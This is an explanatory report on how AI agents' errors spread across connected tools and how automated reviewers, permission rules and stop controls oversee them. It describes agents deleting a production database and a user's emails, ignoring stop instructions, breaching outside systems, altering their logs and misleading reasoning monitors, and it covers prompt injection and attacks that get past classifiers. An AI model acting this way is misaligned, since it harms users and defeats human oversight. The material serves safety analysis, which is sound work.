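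Employers may also struggle to get people to practise unaided. In an early pilot of the coding trial, 35% of participants in the group assigned to work without AI used it. In the next pilot, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

For practice, Marta could plan one trip in five herself before looking at the assistant's proposal. That would take her an hour or two and keep her familiar with fares, refund rules and her employer's policy. Comparing the two plans would also reveal mistakes, both hers and the assistant's, that she would otherwise be unlikely to notice.

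## How errors spread across tools and go unnoticed

Marta can spot a wrong date in her own travel plan or the assistant's by comparing the two, but the error is much harder to find once the assistant has acted on it. Suppose its mail search returns last year's conference invitation, which gives the dates as 6 to 8 May instead of 14 to 16 May. The assistant checks her calendar for the wrong week, finds it free, books a flight and a hotel, and tells the organisers when to expect her. Every tool reports success because each did what the assistant asked. The trace now contains a calendar check and two bookings that seem to confirm the dates, although none of those steps tested whether they were right.

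### Small error rates over many steps

If each step has the same independent chance r of being right, the chance that all n steps are right is rⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the chance that 50 steps are all right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If a check catches and corrects 90% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, the chance would be only about 65%.

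These results assume that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely, and that the check misses errors at random. Marta's wrong dates break the first assumption, because one mistake spoiled everything after it. As an extreme case, suppose one task in 100 starts from a misread email that makes all 50 steps wrong, while the other 99 tasks are perfect. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of tasks now succeed instead of 61%. However, a reviewer who relies on the same misread email will probably approve all 50 wrong steps in the failed task.

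The formula also treats every error as fatal, while a real assistant often notices that a command has failed and tries again. So the 61% figure illustrates how errors accumulate but is not a forecast for any product.

One check at the end can work as well as 50 checks along the way only if every step is reversible, and Marta can't unsend the email to the organisers. If every step were reversible, a final check that caught and repaired 90% of the flawed tasks would leave about 96% of all tasks correct.

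### What connected tools make possible

People usually judge permissions one at a time. Marta might let her assistant read her mail, which seems harmless if it can't share what it finds. Later she might let it send mail, which seems harmless if it has nothing private to send. With both permissions, it can forward a confidential contract to a stranger. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and permission screens don't cover these combinations. In a technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that people may miss when they assess each item separately.

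A credential is text, such as a password or an access token, that a service accepts as proof of permission. An assistant that can read files can also read any credentials saved in them, and may then be able to use services that nobody connected to it. The list of connected tools may therefore omit services the assistant can use.

A restriction can also get lost during a long task. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, many hosts replace the earlier parts with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. If the summary leaves out "don't delete anything until I tell you", the model carries on without the restriction, and the user has no reason to think anything has changed.

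Finally, a model may mistake text it reads for a command, because the user's request and a stranger's email both reach it as text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how security testers put malicious instructions into an email and used them to extract sensitive information through Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user's knowledge. Such an attack depends on connected tools, because the assistant must be able to read outside text, access private information and pass it on.

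### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which customers depended on. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data.

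The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a type of storage disk. It had no credential for the deletion but found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also carried permission to delete live data.

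Railway's API, the interface that programs use, carried out a deletion as soon as it received a valid request. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had a written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the rule was only part of the model's input. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor's settings required approval for commands. If they did, the approval prompt would have shown a deletion request with a long volume number, but no indication that the volume held live data.

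The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups that Railway stored in the same volume, so as far as Crane could tell, that one request was irreversible. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday, as people arrived to collect cars, Crane helped the rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

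Railway eventually recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the backups that seemed lost were only unavailable in its interface. Until the recovery, PocketOS had to run its business for at least a day as if the data were permanently lost.

A customer had already lost a volume through the same API command on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on the website. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) on 1 May that the window now covered the API too, and gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

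Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession. It is weak evidence of what led to the deletion because the model wrote it after the event, but Crane confirms that the listed rules were real.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

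An agent used by Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ignored her instruction to confirm before acting. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts from February 2026 and describes her screenshots. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini in her home. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent was also able to delete messages, which the request did not require, and her instruction was the only safeguard against it doing so.

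The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction at that point. It began trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

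Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued, because her messages telling it to stop came later. The host may have held them until a series of commands finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, she was relying on chat messages to stop the agent, and those worked only if the agent acted on them.

When she reached the computer, she could probably still restore most of the emails, because the commands in her screenshots moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. If the tool had erased mail permanently, she would have lost every email the agent deleted during the three minutes her messages went unanswered.

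Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success had made her overconfident. The problem could not have appeared in her test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction.

### How often agents overreach

Public cases show what can happen but not how often. In October 2026, the press reported that agents had exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs, a figure from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions are off limits. In one, a user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts the code there from the user's account has overreached, even if it also finds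 the correct fix.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. They didn't block the forbidden actions, but they made sure the agent could finish each task without them. The rate of overreach ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

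Agents overreached at similar rates whether the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Malicious instructions led to less overreach (17.6%) than ordinary pressures (23.5%), so better defences against attackers would not solve the problem.

The rate of overreach was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in runs where it did not. A simulated user answered questions and refused any proposal to overreach, so asking could directly prevent it. But the agents decided when to ask, and they may have asked more in runs where they were already being careful. Even so, the result is a reason to keep at least one way for an assistant to consult its user.

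Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found higher rates in a test without attackers. Each of their 648 tasks offers a slower permitted route and a forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has all the contact details it needs, but could search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. In 25,207 runs with 13 models, the most capable models overreached 43% to 61% of the time. Most of this overreach was early collection of data the task didn't need.

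Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overreached in 57% of its runs. It finished without overreaching in only 40% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in 3% of its runs, largely because it did little, completing only 27% of the tasks. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overreaching, so capable agents could usually have stayed within bounds.

Neither rate applies to everyday use. Zhang's tasks were based on cases in which agents had already overreached. Cao's team, which describes its benchmark as a stress test, kept a task only if the agent took a forbidden step in at least two of eight trial runs. Human auditors who checked 20 of its tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%. The two studies also count different actions as overreach, and a benchmark that includes unnecessary looks at customer records will report more overreach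 than one that doesn't.

Cao's tasks also show why errors in a chain are not independent. The result of each permitted step contains a detail that makes a forbidden next step look natural, so completing one step correctly can lead the assistant into an error at the next.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' security filters for a test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that seven models took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen of the 19 came from one model, Claude Mythos 5, so an average across models would be a poor guide to the risk of using any particular one.

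### Incidents that developers noticed late

When an agent exceeds its authority, it does more damage the longer no one notices. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents in their security tests had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents show that even specialist companies with detailed logs can take a long time to notice. The tests measured hacking ability without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how often an assistant working for customers would do this.

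| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for an outside review |
| Anthropic, three other models | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs |
| OpenAI, intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face detected it first and disclosed it on 16 July |

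Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew the access was open. Anthropic started searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

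The AI agent used for that search missed a set of transcripts containing the January incident, as Anthropic reported in a later assessment. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

People could not have reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts alone. At one minute each, that would take about 77 working years of 2,000 hours, and the runs in these incidents, which each contained 10 to 34 hours of work, would need much more than a minute. However, a model that reads logs can make the same mistake as the model that wrote them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated,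 and the monitors accepted this.

OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents using disallowed internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the security test that was causing unusual activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity made an internal service unavailable. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service. It shut the service down and resumed security testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

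The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it and analysed it largely with its own AI, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists this week-long delay among the main findings of OpenAI's report.

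In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the more precise technical report, an alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. Monitoring had raised alarms, but nobody had connected them in time.

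In another case, outside researchers traced posts on a German wiki in June to OpenAI's agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI later acknowledged this. In September, it introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months.

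Detection can be much faster. Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later. But stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

### Logs that nobody reads

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. The other two came from companies that asked not to be named.

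In 25 cases, the agent overreached and did something to conceal it or avoid detection. In five, its steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them "if applied". A company can log every tool call and still not check the logs until a customer complains. An individual user is even less likely to read a log of 200 actions a day.

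The catalogue probably makes detection look easier than it is, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence of its actions would not appear in it. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. Forlini reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion worked hard to alter the logs of their own actions, to fool the program that scored their test. Rein therefore argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as carefully as any other security system, and treat an agent's transcript as untrusted.

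### Limiting the damage

Some errors will get past every check, so it matters how much of the damage people can reverse. A 48-hour delay before deletion would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, because Crane noticed within minutes, but it would not have helped with a silent error discovered on the third day. An undo period protects people only if it lasts longer than they usually take to notice the mistake, and Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. The agent must also be unable to shorten that period. For the same reason, Crane argues that backups should be stored where the command that deletes the original cannot reach them.

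Undo doesn't work for everything. Marta can restore a deleted calendar entry, but she can't take back an email the organisers have read, and she can recover a payment only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. The host has to hold actions like these before they go through.

Staging does this by collecting changes without applying them. Railway's website lists proposed changes, and none take effect until the user deploys them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database bypassed this protection by calling the API directly. Abdelwahab says that Railway's own agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review. However, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reports losing a database and its disk after asking that agent to analyse a connection error. This is one customer's unverified account, and the customer may have approved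 the change without understanding it, in which case staging worked as designed but did not protect the data.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do even when its reasoning goes wrong. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to a workspace or a single project and says the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. They agree that PocketOS's token could do far more than manage domains.

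A project token might not have been enough, though. Abdelwahab says these tokens limit where a program can act, and only Railway's separate system for outside apps lets users grant individual permissions. A token for managing the live site's domains could therefore still have deleted the live site's data. Crane wants tokens also limited by operation, so that a domain token could never delete a volume. Abdelwahab points to Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent using it cannot go rogue. That goes too far, because an agent can still misuse one permitted tool or a combination of them.

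A stop control has to work without the model's cooperation. The host should end the process itself, and the user should be able to trigger this from a phone. The host should also revoke the agent's credentials, in case the agent has started other programs that are still running. Stopping quickly matters because, at one action every three seconds, an agent could take 3,000 actions in the two and a half hours between the start of OpenAI's review and the end of the run.

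A stop button would have saved much of Yue's mail, because her agent was working through a long list, but not PocketOS's database, which a single request deleted before anyone could react. Stopping can also leave a job half done. If Marta stops her assistant after it has cancelled her old flight but before it has booked the new one, she needs a list, from the services themselves, of what it has completed so she can finish the job by hand.

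## Replacing case-by-case approval with rules and automated reviewers

Stop buttons and undo periods help only once an action has begun. Automated reviewers and standing rules are meant to prevent harmful actions without relying on a tired user's attention, and most products use both reviewers and rules.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the sequence of checks that Claude Code applies to every proposed action in auto mode. If one of the user's rules covers the action, that rule usually determines what happens. Claude Code can read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review, except for edits to some sensitive settings. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks it.

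The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the assistant's tool calls. The host removes the assistant's explanations so the assistant cannot argue for an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of emails and web pages, because a stranger could have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the assistant about anything suspicious. The classifier caught fewer unwanted actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest unwanted actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

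Withholding so much information leaves the classifier without some facts it needs. If the assistant cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the assistant looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them and passes the result to the classifier.

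The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic published these figures in March 2026 and has since changed the classifier's model and rules, so today's rate may differ.

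By default, the classifier blocks actions such as destroying files that existed before the session, sending private data outside, changing live systems and switching off security checks. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the assistant chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than requested.

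Users can also set limits in conversation. If a programmer types "don't push" (don't upload changes), the classifier blocks uploads until the programmer lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message. Yue believes her agent lost its instruction this way. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

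### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the assistant normally looks for a safer route and continues working. The user gets a notification and can retry the action with their own approval. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude once tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

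After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, nobody can approve the action, so it stays blocked and Claude continues with the rest of the job.

These limits count refusals, regardless of how much is at stake. They can catch an assistant that keeps trying blocked actions. But if the classifier wrongly allows a single disastrous command, the count stays at zero and the user gets no warning.

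### How Codex Auto-review differs

Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex uses a separate Codex agent to review the assistant's requests to act outside its sandbox. The table compares the two designs, based on their suppliers' documentation.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and edits outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that would need approval |
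| What the reviewer receives | User messages, project instructions and most tool calls | User messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the assistant's visible updates |
| After a block | The assistant learns of the block and tries another way | The assistant gets the reason and an instruction not to seek the same outcome by a workaround |
| After repeated blocks | At 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again | At 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the assistant's turn ends |
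| If the user disagrees | The user can approve a retry | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |

The suppliers made opposite choices about whether their reviewers see tool results. OpenAI's reviewer does, so it can check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that a stranger may have written. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, treats this as a trade-off that every developer of such reviewers faces. More context helps a reviewer judge an action, but it also raises costs and the risk of manipulation.

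In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused only seven of 720 requests, and after four of those refusals the assistant found a safer way to continue. In separate tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real cases, so the two figures can't be used to judge which reviewer is better.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It does not review what the assistant does inside the sandbox, and testers found ways to mislead it. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI therefore adds network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

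### Harm in real sessions

The most relevant evidence on everyday use comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached severity 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

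These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary one. Suppose that, out of equal numbers of sessions, the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, reversing the ranking. Auto mode sessions could attract more flags because they run longer. Auto mode would lose its advantage only if its sessions were flagged at least about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic has not published the flagging rates.

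Auto mode was also still optional in May and June. The people who turned it on may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is.

Because the grader is also a model, it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. It must decide whether the user asked for a harmful action, which is also the hardest judgement for the classifier. If both models read "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared history, the classifier allows the harm and the grader records it as requested, so the 2.4% excludes it. People could test for this by grading a sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

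The result still supports the claim that auto mode does better than typical approval, because it comes from real work and agrees in direction with the experiment on 1,053 paid testers. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and the result is much weaker evidence about users who read every request carefully. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it wrote that the change was "arguably a regression" for such users.

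### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again on other attacks that Anthropic had not received. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied, so the results on unseen attacks are more informative. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss roughly 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 7.8%. The improvement seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic worked from. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard, so the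 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

Trajectory Labs also tested the automated reviewers against prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But these models had almost never fallen for the attacks even with permission checks off, so the reviewer had little left to stop. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, from 19.03% to 5.83%.

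The 720 failed attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem. If all the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4%. But there were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are much alike. Counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 4%, which applies only to attacks similar to those tested. Later in August, Willison (2026) described how an independent researcher had repeatedly got past auto mode.

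Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs tests, hired the research vendor for the 1,053-tester experiment and published the results of both. It also published the miss rates from Apollo's campaign, which Apollo's own account leaves out. Apollo sells monitoring tools and hopes to run more campaigns of this kind. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and keeping test attacks from the developer is good practice. But Anthropic chose what to test and when to publish, and neither set of attacks included human reviewers for comparison.

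### Two reviewers can miss the same things

If automated reviewers and people both miss some harmful actions, using both might seem the obvious answer. How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. The chance that a harmful action gets past both is

P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed)

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their judgement had been independent of auto mode's. Chance would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time.

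The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because some commands were harder for any reviewer to recognise as dangerous. Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 89.6% of the commands. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, and the combined figure would have been about 90.5% if their decisions had been independent.

The result is disappointing mostly because the testers' catch rate was low. Even independent judgement would have added only 1.5 points. But the overlap would matter more with better reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if they miss exactly the same actions, 10% do. A company that adds a second AI reviewer therefore can't just multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many harmful actions will get through.

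A second reviewer is most useful when it has information the first lacks. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to add.

### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules avoid the problems of reviewer fatigue and classifier errors if users write rules that determine whether an action is allowed. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day of email, calendar work and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

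One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review with referral | User-written rules |
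|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time, although the time spent setting them up would be recovered over more than one day.

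The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which sent 199 of the 245 instances of overreach back to the participants, who approved 133. Only 15 more went through under "allow" rules, while "never" rules blocked 31. Every action covered by the private-information rule was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

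It is harder to explain why these participants approved more overreach than the other groups did. People who chose "never" received no prompts, so the people who did receive them may have been more permissive to begin with. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the assistant read private messages for 19 of all 35 people (54%), including those who chose "never", compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that was asked to approve every action. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

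In the automated review group, participants made the final decision on every overreach action. Yan had the model judge each action once, before the study, and it referred all seven overreach actions to participants, along with three necessary ones, including booking a $35 ride to the airport. Participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three actions the user needed. In effect, the study compares people's decisions under three kinds of permission system and does not test a reviewer that acts alone.

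Also, some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. The assistant offered to phone the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 participants whose rules passed this offer on to them accepted it. Many travellers would be glad of the call, and an action that goes beyond the original request becomes authorised when the user agrees to it. Other approvals are harder to defend. Participants received 56 requests for actions they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have been clicking through a simulation with no money at stake. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

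Participants' "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. A rule such as "never delete" depends on a person or program correctly identifying the tools it covers. Yan built a program that does this with a language model. When Yan simulated rules that banned a whole category of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

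Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", how many later prompts to expect. An assistant could also propose narrower rules based on past decisions. If Marta always approves messages to her conference organisers, it could offer to allow those without asking, but still ask about new recipients.

### What automated reviewers still miss

An assistant can avoid every forbidden action and still do the job badly. Marta's flight, for example, clashes with her dentist's appointment. Auto mode's classifier would miss this because it never receives the contents of her calendar. A reviewer built like Codex's could see the calendar, but it is designed to stop serious harm such as leaked data or destroyed files, not an inconvenient flight. Reviewers of this kind also let much ordinary work through unexamined, so they would not catch a wrong figure in a spreadsheet inside the project folder.

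Even when an action is dangerous, the reviewer can misjudge whether the user wanted it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, the user had approved something similar earlier or had given a broad instruction that did not mention the risky step. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left open how far the assistant should go or how much it could put at risk. Auto mode missed far more than the 17% Anthropic reported. They chose these requests for their ambiguity and tested an early version, so the result shows where the reviewer is weakest rather than how it performs overall.

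The reviewer and the assistant may also share blind spots. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and reviews the actions of other Claude models, so their training may lead both to misread a situation in the same way. Hiding the assistant's explanations from the classifier gives some protection, because such explanations misled the monitors that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident.

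Automated reviewers also face situations that their rules don't cover. Anthropic launched auto mode with more than twenty rules about what to block, and its documentation lists further rules in at least seven later versions, some as specific as one against turning off a test that guards a login system. Each addition is an improvement, but it covers an action that earlier defaults did not specifically name. The classifier can apply general principles where no rule exists, and Apollo's results on unseen attacks suggest that it often does. However, a new kind of tool or attack can still appear before anyone has tested the reviewer on it.

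Someone therefore has to check the reviewer. Its refusals are easy to inspect, since there are few of them and users complain about the wrong ones, but its misses are harder to find because they are among the actions it allowed. An auditor who read all seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot would learn about false alarms but nothing about the 713 approvals. The auditor would have to sample those approvals, or plant harmful actions and count how many get through, as Apollo Research did. Apollo argues for repeating such tests whenever a supplier changes its reviewer or releases a riskier model. Repeated tests matter because suppliers can change a reviewer without the user's involvement. Anthropic, for example, can switch the classifier's model from its own servers. Marta has no practical way to run these tests, so she must rely on the supplier or on outsiders the supplier gives access to.

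Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he thinks the remaining risk is a reason to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Limiting access does not depend on a reviewer's judgement, but it also prevents some of the work people want assistants to do.

### Sending only some decisions to a person

Under selective escalation, automated checks settle the clear cases and a person decides the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically and sending irreversible, unfamiliar, far-reaching or uncertain ones to a person. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, so that reviewers don't have to skim requests.

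Some evidence suggests that reviewing selected cases works better than reviewing everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more than blanket oversight did, with false alarms held at 1%.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled how sending people too many cases could make a system less safe. The model has an automated guard that scores each of 125 actions by a coding assistant for risk, then allows it or refers it to a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

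r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it refers too few actions to the person, but if it refers too many, harmless requests use up the person's attention before the dangerous ones arrive.

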